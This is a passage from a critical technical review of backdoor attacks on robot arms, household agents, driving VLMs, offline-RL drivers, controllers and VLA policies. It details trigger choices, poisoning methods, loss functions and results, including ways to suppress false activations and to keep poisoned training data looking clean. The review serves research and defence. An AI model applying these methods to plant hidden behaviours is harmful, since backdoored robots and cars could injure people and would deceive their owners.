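| MiniGPT-v2 | 31% | 9% | 24% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen-vl-max-latest | 80% | 24% | 48% | 74% | 76% |
| Average | 59% | 17% | 35% | 56% | 44% |

The quality of the victim's robot limits the attack. With OWLv2 or MiniGPT-v2, the arm completed only about a third of its normal tasks and did no better on the attacker's commands. With Qwen-vl-max, it completed 89% of normal tasks and 83% of the attacker's chosen-object commands. MiniGPT-v2's score of zero probably means it couldn't locate the person, though Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

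Some of the lower figures arise because four of the 18 requests, such as "turn off the light", name only one object, and the swapping and stalling attacks need more than one. Those two attacks can therefore score at most 14 out of 18, or 78%. Stalling came close to that limit with both Qwen models. An unreliable arm could also produce stalling by accident more easily than the other effects, because a robot that fails to grasp anything leaves everything where it was. The researchers don't report how often that happened without the trigger.

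GPT-4o sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for the blue block. This may be why the swap attack reduced normal success with Qwen-vl-max from 89% to 72% (16 tasks to 13). The stall and chosen-object attacks didn't reduce it.

The fine-tuned module is the most similar of these to the backdoors in earlier sections, and it performed worst. In a separate test with new requests, it altered the list correctly for 38% of triggered pictures from the phone used to collect its training data, 32% from the UR3e's camera, and 22% from the camera of a smaller arm, a myCobot 280. Unfamiliar object names lowered its accuracy more than unfamiliar pictures did, which is unsurprising given that it had seen only four pairs of names. The myCobot arm itself appears only in demonstrations, in which a CD makes it try to put a bin in some rubbish and move a person to a triangular board.

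Liu and colleagues had already used their contextual attack to drive a real vehicle into boxes when Wang and colleagues published *TrojanRobot*. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the contextual attack worked only in simulators and to call their own attack the first robot backdoor in the physical world. The mistake is odd because Aishan Liu is an author of both papers. *TrojanRobot* has a better claim to be the first such attack on a physical robot arm.

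### A backdoor or ordinary tampering?

Someone who can insert software between a robot's planner and its object finder could change the commands directly with a few lines of code, so *TrojanRobot* may not show a weakness in AI models.

Wang and colleagues place the attacker in the supply chain. Many robots use LLMs and VLMs that a large company runs on its own servers, so an attacker can't poison the training data or replace the weights. But the robot's owner may hire an outside firm to connect these models to the arm, and that firm can add a module without changing any of the trusted models. They argue that one more component is unlikely to attract attention, since a modular robot already has many. They define a backdoor by the behaviour of the whole robot, not of any single model in it.

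A dishonest contractor is a plausible threat, and other researchers also assume a malicious provider. The attack also shows that an owner can't confirm a robot is safe by checking each named model separately. But the attacker needs much more power than someone who publishes a poisoned dataset, and leaves more evidence. The GPT-4o version makes three extra calls to GPT-4o for every request, one to extract the object names, one to check for the trigger and one to rewrite the command. A review of the code or the network traffic would reveal these calls, while a backdoor in a model's weights leaves no such trace.

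Under the definition used here, the fine-tuned module is a backdoored model, because training planted the behaviour in its weights. The GPT-4o version is closer to software tampering that uses a VLM as an object detector. Retraining the planner or the object finder would not stop either version, because those two components are clean. The four kinds of image distortion that the researchers tried also had little effect. Removing the module would end the attack.

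### A knife in view

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) puts trigger detection and planning in the same model. The paper, later presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, concerns household agents in which a VLM chooses the next action based on the current camera image, the request and a written history of events so far. The actions are fairly high-level, such as moving to the refrigerator or grasping an object, and a simulator performs them. As in BALD, the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model that looks like an ordinary improvement.

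In one simulator, OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the planted behaviour was to pick it up and place it on the sofa. In the other, a version of the ALFRED household benchmark, the agent had to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine actions on average. If t̂ is the first step at which the object is visible, the attacker wants

$$\pi(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{normal}}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t), & t<\hat t\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{attack}}(a_t \mid q, h_t, v_t), & t\ge \hat t\end{cases}$$

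where π is the probability of choosing action a_t, given the request q, the history h_t and the current image v_t. The switch is permanent. The agent has to continue with the plan even when the knife is out of view, and it no longer receives the old images, so it presumably relies on the written history to know what it has started.

The training data came from two kinds of run. In the first, ordinary VLMs carried out normal tasks in rooms without the trigger. In the second, a VLM worked normally until the trigger object came into view, and then a scripted controller took over and performed the attack. Models fine-tuned on this mixture learned the planted behaviour, but they performed it far too often when the trigger was absent. InternVL3, an open VLM, activated the backdoor in 81.3% of ALFRED runs that contained no vase.

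### Why paired scenes remove the false activations

Besides containing a vase, the attack examples in the mixed data come from different rooms and requests than the normal ones, and all of them begin partway through a task. A model can use any of these differences to predict which kind of action comes next, and nothing in the data shows that only the vase matters.

Zhan and colleagues added a second stage, which they call contrastive trigger learning. They removed the vase from the simulated room and replayed the actions that had led up to its first appearance. This gave them two images with the same history, one with the vase and one without. They then trained the model to prefer the attack action for the first image and the normal action for the second.

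The main part of the loss compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the end of the first stage. Let m be how far training has since shifted the model's preference towards the attack action and away from the normal one, measured as a difference in log-probabilities and multiplied by a constant. For a pair of images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \log\!\big(1+e^{-m_{+}}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{\,m_{-}}\big)$$

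where m₊ is the shift for the image with the object and m₋ is the shift for the image without it. Both shifts are zero when the second stage begins, so the loss starts at 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Suppose that the model now becomes more inclined to attack in both images by the same amount. One term falls, but the other rises by more. The same happens if it becomes less inclined to attack in both. The loss can approach zero only if m₊ rises while m₋ falls, and the only thing that differs between the two inputs is the object.

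The full loss includes another term that directly rewards the preferred action, which keeps the model's outputs sensible. Zhan and colleagues also mixed in ordinary examples from the first stage.

Ni and colleagues used clean twins for a similar purpose in driving, but a simulator can render the same room with and without a vase, so the images contain no traces of editing that the model could learn instead of the vase. The second stage also trains the model on the choice between the two actions, whereas Ni and colleagues only rewarded the right answer to each image.

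### Better at the attack than at the housework

These are the results for the two open models, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, before and after the second stage. Attack success means the object ended up where the attacker wanted it. The false activation rate is the share of whole runs without the object in which the agent began the planted reasoning.

| Model and simulator | Clean success | Attack success | False activations |
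|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 10% → 18% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 7.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-VL, ALFRED | 17% → 34% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 22.5% → 0% |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 11% → 23% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 0% |
| InternVL3, ALFRED | 16% → 26% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 81.3% → 0% |

False activations fell to zero in all four cases, which is the paper's most convincing result. Each test set had 100 runs without the object, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of runs. But each run contains many decisions, with normal training runs averaging about 23 actions in OmniGibson and 10 in ALFRED, so zero false activations in 100 runs is stronger evidence than zero in 100 separate images.

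Even after the second stage, the agents completed only 18 to 34% of normal tasks. Three of the four were at least three times as likely to complete the attack as a normal task. The attack was always the same short task, while normal tasks varied. A buyer might not find the low scores suspicious, because the models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned without a backdoor completed only 17 to 32%. Each backdoored model scored one to four percentage points higher than its clean counterpart, but with 100 tasks per model, differences that small could be due to chance.

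Each simulator had 100 test scenarios with the object, so the attack success rate of 77.9% can't be a plain count out of 100. Zhan and colleagues may have excluded runs in which the agent never came across the knife. If so, the figure measures how often the attack succeeds once the agent has seen the knife, and an attacker who left one somewhere in the house would succeed less often.

Both stages were necessary. When the researchers skipped the first and trained Qwen2-VL only on paired scenes, it recognised when to switch to the attack almost perfectly in OmniGibson, but its attack success was at most 67.6% and it completed no more than 4% of normal tasks.

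GPT-4o was harder to corrupt. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, which didn't support preference training with images, so they could use only the first stage of their method. At first, the attack never succeeded in either simulator, even with the largest share of attack examples they tried, which they attribute to the model's safety training. Another round of fine-tuning raised the success rate to 32.4% in OmniGibson and 55.8% in ALFRED, but the backdoor was easy to notice. It activated in 10% and 19.5% of runs without the trigger object, and in ALFRED the model completed only 14% of normal tasks, compared with 36% after fine-tuning without the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether paired scenes would have fixed these problems, as they did in the open models.

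### Knives in the garden

In the main tests, the knives lay in likely places such as kitchen worktops and living-room tables. Zhan and colleagues also put them in a bathroom, a garden, a supermarket, a garage and a hallway, and the backdoor activated in 92.3% of cases. There were 27 tasks, but 92.3% matches 24 out of 26, which again suggests that they left out a run in which the knife never came into view. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 76 to 98%. The figure counts only activations, not how often the agent then got the knife to a sofa, which a garden or a supermarket may not have.

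OmniGibson made recognition easier by drawing a labelled box around every object relevant to the task, including the knife. ALFRED had no boxes, and in most of the failed attacks there, the backdoor never activated, often because the vase was small or partly hidden. But part of a vase was sometimes enough to activate it, and so were several vases that looked different from one another. Rewording the agent's standing instructions, as a new owner might, reduced attack success for Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson from 77.9% to 65.9%.

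A backdoor that responds to any knife or any vase has the same drawback as BALD's kitchen trigger. Almost every home has a kitchen knife, so the agent would start carrying knives to the sofa soon after delivery, with no attacker involved. The false activation rate of zero doesn't reflect this problem, because the researchers measured it only in rooms without the trigger. A practical attack would need a rarer object or a particular combination of objects, which Zhan and colleagues leave to future work.

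They also tested only in simulation. *TrojanRobot* gives a rough idea of how much an attack's success rate can fall on real hardware. Its chosen-object attack succeeded in 90% of simulated trials and 44% of trials on the UR3e, although the robot also did not have to find the objects in those simulations.

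## Reflections, graffiti and the movement of other cars as driving triggers, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who uses a balloon or a traffic cone as a trigger has to get it in front of the car at the right moment. From 2025, researchers built driving backdoors triggered by things already found on roads, such as reflections, painted walls and other cars. These triggers attract less attention but may be harder for an attacker to control. Most of the tests used edited images or a simulator, so they are better evidence of what a model can learn than of what would work on a street.

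### Reflections that lengthen the answer

In May 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, trained driving VLMs to give a much longer answer whenever a faint reflection appeared in the front camera's image. They took pictures of six things that a windscreen might reflect (a person, a bicycle, a car, a motorbike, a bus and a bird) and blended them into road images with a formula borrowed from an earlier attack on image classifiers:

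$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x_R \otimes k)$$

Here x is the road image, x_R is the picture of the object, k is a filter that makes the picture look like a reflection, and α is a small number that keeps it faint. The formula adds the two images because glass lets light through from the road and reflects some light from elsewhere, and the camera records roughly the sum.

This is a digital trigger that imitates a physical one, because software added every reflection. The test was open-loop. The models answered questions from DriveLM, a dataset about recorded driving scenes, each with pictures from six cameras around the car.

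The planted behaviour was unusual because it was meant to delay the answer while keeping it correct. In the manipulated examples, an irrelevant passage came before the normal answer, either a promise of a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update. A language model generates text one small piece, or token, at a time, so a planner that needs the advice at the end has to wait for the passage to finish. A tester who checked only whether the answers were right could miss the attack.

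With a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor worked less than half the time. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produced the planted passage, and the averages are over the six objects.

| Model and passage | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, story | 0% (person) | 5% | 22% (bicycle) |
| Qwen2-VL, update notice | 12% (motorbike) | 32% | 46% (car) |
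| LLaMA-Adapter, story | 13% (bus) | 21% | 28% (motorbike) |
| LLaMA-Adapter, update notice | 22% (car) | 34% | 43% (bicycle) |

With the bicycle as trigger, the attack's success rate on LLaMA-Adapter rose from 3% when Liu and colleagues manipulated 5% of the training images to 71% when they manipulated 20%. But altering one image in five requires control of much of the dataset. The figures for different poisoning rates also call for some caution, because the results for the two passages are identical to the second decimal at every rate except 10%. The researchers may have run only one of the two tests at the other rates.

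The claim that the answers stayed correct is better supported for LLaMA-Adapter than for Qwen2-VL. A ChatGPT-based grader gave LLaMA-Adapter between 70 and 73 out of 100 with every object and passage. Qwen2-VL's scores ranged from 25 to 72, so some of its versions were probably giving poor answers as well as long ones.

The backdoored models also reacted to triggers that differed from the ones used in training. A model trained with reflections in the front camera produced the passage for 43% of triggered inputs from that camera and for 37% when the reflection appeared in the rear camera. Models trained on bicycle reflections also reacted to motorbike reflections. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage for the attacker, who needn't match the trigger exactly, but it is also a drawback because a model that reacts to reflections in general could react to ordinary ones on wet roads and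 shop windows. The researchers give no false activation rate and didn't test photographs of real reflections, so it is unknown how often that would happen.

### How far a car travels while it waits

Liu and colleagues argue that a long answer could delay braking or steering, but they measured length in words, not time. In their example with LLaMA-Adapter, the motorbike and the story, the average answer grew from 176.7 words on clean images to 228.8 on triggered ones. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes this as a measured increase in computation. The 30% increase is small compared with another result in the survey, in which adversarial images made ordinary VLMs' answers about eight times as long without any tampering with training.

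However, the average understates what happens when the attack succeeds. The planted passage appeared in only 28% of the triggered answers. If those answers account for all of the added text, each one was longer by about

$$\frac{228.8-176.7}{0.28} \approx 186 \text{ words}$$

Turning words into metres requires an assumed generation speed. If v is the car's speed, w is the number of added words and r is the number of tokens generated per second, the car travels an extra

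$$d = v \times \frac{1.3\,w}{r}$$

where 1.3 is a typical number of tokens per English word. At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. For r, there are measurements of Alpamayo, a driving VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *FlashDrive* gives 56.4 tokens a second for version 1.5 on a workstation graphics card. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, measured 10.12 for the first version on a smaller desktop machine. Neither model contained the backdoor.

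| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Status of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 added words, faster machine | 1.2 s | 17 m | Assumed |
| 52 added words, slower machine | 6.7 s | 93 m | Assumed |
| 186 added words, faster machine | 4.3 s | 60 m | Assumed |
| 186 added words, slower machine | 24 s | 330 m | Assumed |
| GPT-6 Astra commanding a real car, no backdoor | 4.9 s | 68 m | Measured at low speed |
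| Claude Fable 5.1 commanding a real car, no backdoor | 22.2 s | 308 m | Measured at low speed |

The last two rows come from *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), which let general-purpose VLMs steer a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The delays are median times from a model's previous action to its next driving command. The car moved at walking or jogging pace and kept going while a command was running, so it had typically driven about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and a new command from GPT-6 Astra taking effect. In one failed attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 issued a command for a right turn 20 seconds after its last picture, but the turn was too gentle for the bend and the safety driver had to brake. Delay wasn't the only cause, but the case shows how a command that sounds reasonable can be wrong for the car's position when the command arrives.

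Even without a backdoor, a car that waited for answers from LLaMA-Adapter, the victim model, would react too slowly. An ordinary answer of 177 words would take about four seconds on the faster machine, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 57 metres. According to Jeon and colleagues, Alpamayo normally generates only 11 to 20 tokens of reasoning before a trajectory. A lengthening attack would make a much bigger difference to a model like that, but nobody has planted this backdoor in one.

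Whether the delay becomes dangerous depends on what the car does in the meantime. *VidDoS* (2026), an attack that lengthens the output of video models without planting a backdoor, assumes a system that can't process a new request until it has finished the last one. During a long answer, the car gets no new advice, even if a pedestrian steps out. The analysis also allows 2.72 seconds for a human driver to take over, during which a car at 50 km/h travels another 38 metres. If a hazard is five seconds away, that leaves at most 2.3 seconds for the model. The assumed delay of 1.2 seconds would fit within that limit, but the delay of 4.3 seconds would not.

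The planner in *GridDriver* (2026) avoids the wait by outputting the path first and generating its explanation while later camera frames come in. Limiting the output's length would also shorten the delay, but because the planted passage comes first, a tight limit could cut off all of the driving advice.

### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, published in April 2026, describes an attack called GLA. Its trigger combines graffiti on a wall near the road with an instruction in Chinese instead of English, and the backdoor is supposed to activate only when both are present.

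Stable Diffusion, an image model, added the graffiti to existing street photographs by filling in selected areas such as walls. It can vary the graffiti's style and position and match the lighting, which makes the result less conspicuous than a pasted patch. Someone could paint graffiti on a real wall, but in these experiments the visual trigger was digital and the test was open-loop.

The attacks targeted two versions of a small question-answering model, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The model is called DriveVLM but is unrelated to the trajectory-planning system of that name described earlier. The attack success rate is the share of triggered examples for which the model began its answer with a fixed piece of text chosen by the attacker. It does not measure whether the model recommended a dangerous manoeuvre.

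For comparison, the researchers also planted backdoors with only one of the two triggers. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the smaller model, then for the larger one.

| Poisoning rate | Both triggers | Chinese only | Graffiti only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% / 75% | 60% / 95% | 10% / 5% |
| 5% | 85% / 95% | 95% / 90% | 15% / 10% |
| 10% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 65% / 20% |

The change of language clearly accounts for most of the combined trigger's effect. On the larger model, the Chinese instruction alone averaged 95% over the three poisoning rates, slightly more than the 90% for the combination. This is unsurprising, because the training questions were in English and a question in Chinese differs from them in almost every token. The graffiti changes only part of the background, varies from image to image and is unrelated to the question.

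According to the paper, the graffiti still helps by preventing false activations. With both triggers, the false activation rate was zero except in the smaller model at 10% poisoning, where it was 0.56%. With Chinese alone, the smaller model also had a rate of 0.53% at 5% poisoning. Each of these percentages matches one false activation among about 180 or 190 clean examples, so the claimed benefit rests on a single answer. The success rates are all multiples of five, which suggests as few as 20 triggered examples. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

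There is a more serious gap in the evidence that the backdoor needs both graffiti and a question in Chinese. The single-trigger results come from separate models that the researchers trained with only graffiti or only Chinese. To support the claim, they would have to test the model trained on both triggers with a Chinese question and no graffiti, but the published tests don't include this. If Chinese alone activates the backdoor, ordinary users would set it off the first time they asked a question in Chinese.

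Different people would also control the two parts of the trigger, the graffiti and the language of the instruction. Anyone with a spray can could paint the graffiti, although they would need a wall on the car's route. In many research systems the developer fixes the question in advance, so changing it would require access to the car's software. In a car that takes spoken requests, the passenger chooses the language. An outsider could paint a wall and wait for a Chinese-speaking passenger to pass it, but the graffiti is the much weaker half of the trigger.

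The paper's claim that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary performance, which would make the backdoor harder to notice, is only partly true. In the smaller model, BLEU-1, which measures overlap with the words of the reference answers, rose from 62.0 to an average of 64.4. But two other measures of similarity to those answers fell, ROUGE-L from 72.0 to 70.1 and CIDEr from 3.20 to 3.07. BLEU-1 also rose with each of the three older attacks the researchers tried for comparison, so the increase may have little to do with graffiti or Chinese.

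### Two cars passing at once

Graffiti stays in one place, so the attacker has to wait for the victim to drive past. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, September 2025) instead uses a pattern in how nearby cars move, which can follow the victim. It plants the backdoor in driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded driving in which each action has a numerical reward.

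Each of these drivers receives a list of 259 numbers describing the car's speed and heading, the route ahead and the distances to surrounding objects, and outputs steering and throttle. The drivers are not language models and don't process images. The attacker is a dishonest annotation company that can alter the actions and rewards in the dataset but doesn't control the training.

The attack used three patterns:

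- Two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side.
- One car passes while another overtakes and moves in front of the victim.
- One car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while another overtakes.

Working out every position by hand would be slow, so the researchers wrote each pattern as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen. For two cars passing together, it is

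$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[s_1,e_1]}\,(c_1 \in R_1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[s_2,e_2]}\,(c_2 \in R_2)$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the positions of the two cars and R₁ and R₂ are the areas they have to reach. F means "at some moment between these times", and ∧ means that both statements must be true. A program simulated many combinations of speed and starting position and scored how well each satisfied the formula. A positive score meant that the cars had performed the trigger.

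Runs with a clearly negative score were also useful for training. A driving model trained without them treated one passing car much like two, and it failed on 78 to 100% of its journeys in scenes that only resembled the trigger. After the researchers added such scenes to the training data, as Jiao and colleagues had done with text descriptions, the failure rate in them fell to 13% or less.

The closed-loop test ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that rendered the trigger cars as part of the traffic. It measured the share of 100 journeys in which the driver failed to reach its destination for any reason. With 10% poisoning and a sudden left turn as the planted action, two cars passing together made the backdoored driver fail every journey on easy, medium and hard maps. With the braking pattern, it failed 56 to 90% of journeys. Without a trigger, backdoored drivers failed 0 to 34% of journeys,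 compared with 0 to 23% for a driver with no backdoor.

The attack's effect depended on the driving model's training method. With behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions, the attacked model failed 90% of triggered journeys on the easy map. On the hard map it failed 31% of journeys with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect. This matters for VLAs because many also learn by imitating demonstrations.

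Chen and colleagues checked how often the patterns occur by chance in recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing together made up 0.13% of all passing events. If other cars pass the victim 100 times an hour, it would encounter the trigger about once every eight hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would encounter it about 130 times a day, and the manufacturer would soon have to investigate the unexplained left turns.

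The researchers also tried two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded actions to remove sudden changes reduced failures from 100% to between 21 and 31% when the planted action was braking, but had no effect when it was the left turn. Limiting the training updates and adding noise to them didn't reduce failures for either action.

### A trigger without image recognition

Even the simple controller that holds a car's speed or keeps it in lane can have a backdoor. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues manipulated the operating data used to tune two standard types of controller, PID and LQR. These are short formulas that turn an error, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, into a correction.

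The manipulated data make the controller amplify disturbances that repeat at one chosen frequency. A particular driving manoeuvre or a set of patches on the road can act as the trigger by producing disturbances at that frequency. The controller doesn't need to recognise an object or a scene.

Burbano and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in simulations and physical experiments. The backdoor caused a crash in every adaptive cruise control trial and made the lane-keeping car steer into the opposing lane. Neither happened without the backdoor. A clean VLM would not protect against this attack if the controller beneath it carried the backdoor.

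### What the movement trigger implies for models that read video

Chen and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to a VLM or a VLA. Their driver received accurate distances from the simulator, whereas a camera-based model would first have to detect both cars and judge their positions. The trigger may also be simpler than its name implies. The 259 numbers describe only the current moment, so the driver may have reacted to where the cars were and not to how they got there. If so, a model that sees only single pictures could learn a similar trigger.

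A trigger that depends on movement works only on a model that compares pictures over time. Alpamayo does this to a limited extent. According to Jeon and colleagues, it receives the four most recent pictures from each of four cameras, taken a tenth of a second apart. These can show which cars are gaining on it, but overtaking takes several seconds, so each set of pictures covers only part of the manoeuvre.

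*BadDreamer* provides the closest evidence on video. It attacks a model that predicts the next few frames of a driving video and passes its internal prediction to a module that plans the path. In the manipulated clips, the trigger is a yellow delivery rider who approaches in the first four frames and is missing from the next four. The model learns to predict that this rider will vanish. The planning module then receives a prediction of a clear road, although its own training data were clean.

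With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model left the rider out of its prediction and planned to continue forward in 86% of triggered clips, compared with 12.5% for a model without the backdoor. The rate fell to 65% when the test included clips that showed the rider in only some of the first four frames. The trigger was not very specific, since a rider in blue caused the same failure 25% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31%. The tests were open-loop, used recorded video with the rider edited in, and did not measure collisions.

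The drop from 86% to 65% suggests that the backdoor responds to evidence from several frames, as a movement trigger would. It doesn't show that the rider's motion matters, because a rider who stays in view longer also gives the model more chances to recognise the yellow jacket. Testing a clip in which the same rider stands still for all four frames would distinguish between the two explanations.

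## BadVLA and the first backdoor in an end-to-end robot policy, May 2025

The driving VLMs and household planners described so far rely on other software to control movement, whereas a VLA outputs the movement commands itself. In May 2025, a team from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and Lehigh University in the United States published *BadVLA*, which they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for VLAs. They later presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The backdoor is untargeted, so it only makes the robot's task fail.

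### Why VLAs looked hard to backdoor

BadVLA gives three reasons why older attacks might not work on a VLA. A robot task can take hundreds of steps, so later commands may weaken the effect of a trigger at any one step. The model also combines images, words and actions so closely that an attacker who changes one input can't easily control the output. Finally, robot data are scarce, and manipulated examples that work in many scenes are expensive to produce.

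The first reason applies mainly to an attacker who wants a particular result. Making a robot carry a knife to a sofa requires a long series of suitable commands, but a few bad ones can make it drop a can. A long task may even help an untargeted attack, because errors have more time to build up.

The team tried two simpler attacks on OpenVLA to show that the problem was real. In the first, they added a fixed trigger to some of the training images and paired each one with a random movement command. In the second, they used a loss that pushed the commands for triggered images as far as possible from the correct ones. After either attack, the model failed every task in all four LIBERO suites, with or without the trigger.

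In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) attribute such collapses to what they call gradient interference. Each training step changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. If the normal task and the backdoor require opposite changes to the same weights, the model may learn neither. In the paper's tests of simple data poisoning, task success fell to between 4.5% and 16.1%.

Other groups made plain data poisoning work later in 2025, so such a conflict isn't inevitable. The random commands may explain part of the collapse in the first attack, because they have no pattern for a model to learn. The two failures are therefore weak evidence that VLAs in general are hard to backdoor.

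### Stage one changes what the model sees

BadVLA first states its objective as the single untargeted loss described earlier, but its method replaces that loss with two training stages, each of which changes a different part of the model.

In stage one, only the vision part learns, which is the part that turns an image into numerical features. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference and minimise this loss, given here in slightly simplified notation:

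$$\mathcal{L}_{1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f(x_i')-f(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here x_i is a clean input, and x_i′ is the same input with the trigger added. The features from the model being trained are f, and those from the frozen copy are f_ref. The double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between two sets of features, and the positive number α weights the second term.

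The first term keeps the features of clean images close to their original values. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the features of a triggered image move away from those of the same image without the trigger. This term is zero when the two images have the same features, so the model can lower the loss only by detecting the trigger and changing its features in response.

Ni and colleagues also used pairs of images with and without a trigger, but they taught their driving model a different answer for each image. The loss in *BadVLA* contains no answers or actions, so stage one needs no demonstrations of a robot misbehaving. This avoids much of the problem of scarce data.

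### Stage two is ordinary training

In stage two, the researchers freeze the vision part and train the language model and the action decoder on clean demonstrations, using the usual imitation loss. The trigger doesn't appear in this stage, so someone who inspected only these data would find nothing wrong.

Stage two restores the robot's normal abilities. After stage one alone, the model failed every ordinary task, even though the first term of the loss is supposed to preserve clean features. The small changes that remained in those features were apparently enough to disrupt the rest of the model. Stage two adapts the language model and the action decoder to the slightly altered clean features, but not to the triggered ones.

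### Why the robot drifts off course

The researchers measured the separation with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

where h and h′ are the features of the clean and the triggered image. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Before stage one the similarity was 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. The model was almost ignoring the trigger, as it should, because a mug elsewhere on the table has no bearing on how to pick up a tin of soup. After stage one the similarity was 0.21, or about 78 degrees. Stage two can't close this gap, because the vision part is frozen.

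When the trigger appears, the action decoder therefore receives features unlike any in its training. It still outputs seven numbers, but nothing in the training data makes them suitable for the scene, so the robot can fail without having learned a bad action. Similarly, a curve fitted to points between 0 and 1 has a value at 10, but the points don't determine what that value should be.

A wrong command also changes the next image, because it leaves the arm in a slightly unusual position. The model then has to process an unfamiliar view as well as the trigger. This feedback can be a problem even in models without a backdoor. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the errors of a robot that learns by imitation can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection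 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes how a model that makes small errors on recorded demonstrations can make much larger ones when it controls the robot. If every step enlarged a position error by 5%, for example, an error of 0.1 millimetres would grow to about 13 millimetres in 100 steps, which could be enough for a gripper to miss the rim of a cup. The problem is worse in a backdoored robot, because the trigger can add a new error at every step.

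The paths plotted in *BadVLA* are consistent with this explanation. With the trigger in view, the gripper starts normally, gradually leaves its usual path and then misses the object. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't give the average distance from the normal path at each step. It is also unclear why the motion starts normally when the features are already wrong in the first image. The opening movements may be so similar across tasks that the model produces them whatever the image shows.

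*TrustVLA* reports that the model's uncertainty normally varies across the image but became nearly uniform in the later layers when the trigger was present. This suggests that the model was less able to tell the objects that mattered from the background. The same pattern appeared in a second attack with a different training method, so it may not be specific to BadVLA.

### Results with a block, a mug and a stick

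The team tested three triggers on OpenVLA: a digital pixel block, a simulated red mug and a simulated red stick. Each cell gives the backdoored model's task success rate in per cent, first without the trigger and then with it.

| LIBERO suite | Pixel block | Red mug | Red stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 95.0 / 0 | 96.7 / 0 | 93.3 / 5.0 |
| Goal | 95.0 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 | 93.3 / 0 |
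| Object | 96.7 / 0 | 100 / 5.0 | 100 / 0 |
| Spatial | 96.7 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 | 93.3 / 0 |

Unmodified models completed 95.0 to 98.3% of the same tasks without a trigger and 93.3 to 98.3% with one. The trigger objects therefore had little effect on their own, and the backdoor caused the failures.

Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 60, which would be six attempts at each of ten tasks. Without the trigger, each backdoored model succeeded in at most three fewer trials than its unmodified counterpart, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger tests support the main result. With 500 trials in each suite, *TrustVLA* found that models with this backdoor completed 94.0 to 98.6% of tasks without the trigger and none with it.

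The second model, SpatialVLA, had to pick up a drinks can, pick up another object and move one object near another in the SimplerEnv simulator. It succeeded in 70% of trials on each task without the trigger and in none with it. The unmodified model succeeded in 80% of trials with the can and 70% on the other two tasks. These rates are all multiples of ten, so there may have been as few as ten trials per task. Zero successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The *BadVLA* website's videos of these tasks show only the pixel block, so this test may not have included the physical triggers. Li, Zhao and colleagues later extended the attack to a third model, π0-fast, which failed almost 99% of simulated tasks with the red mug in view.

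The researchers also varied the size and position of the trigger. A trigger covering 1% of the image worked slightly less well than one covering 5 or 10%, and placing it in the centre or a corner made little difference. The position result suggests that a real object could work as a trigger even though it won't always appear in the same place. But moving a trigger around an image doesn't reproduce changes in lighting, viewing angle or occlusion.

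All the tests in the paper were simulated, although it describes the mug and stick as simulating real-world conditions. The paper calls the mug red, but the website labels it yellow. This may be only a labelling mistake, but colour can matter. In a separate attack by Zhao and colleagues, orange mugs had much less effect than red ones. The paper's conclusion names RT-2, an earlier VLA from Google, as one of the models tested, but the results cover only OpenVLA and SpatialVLA.

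The paper also reports that the backdoor survived image compression, added noise and further training. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) dispute the last claim, having measured an attack score of only 36.6% on a real arm after further training on clean data.

### Working out the attack score

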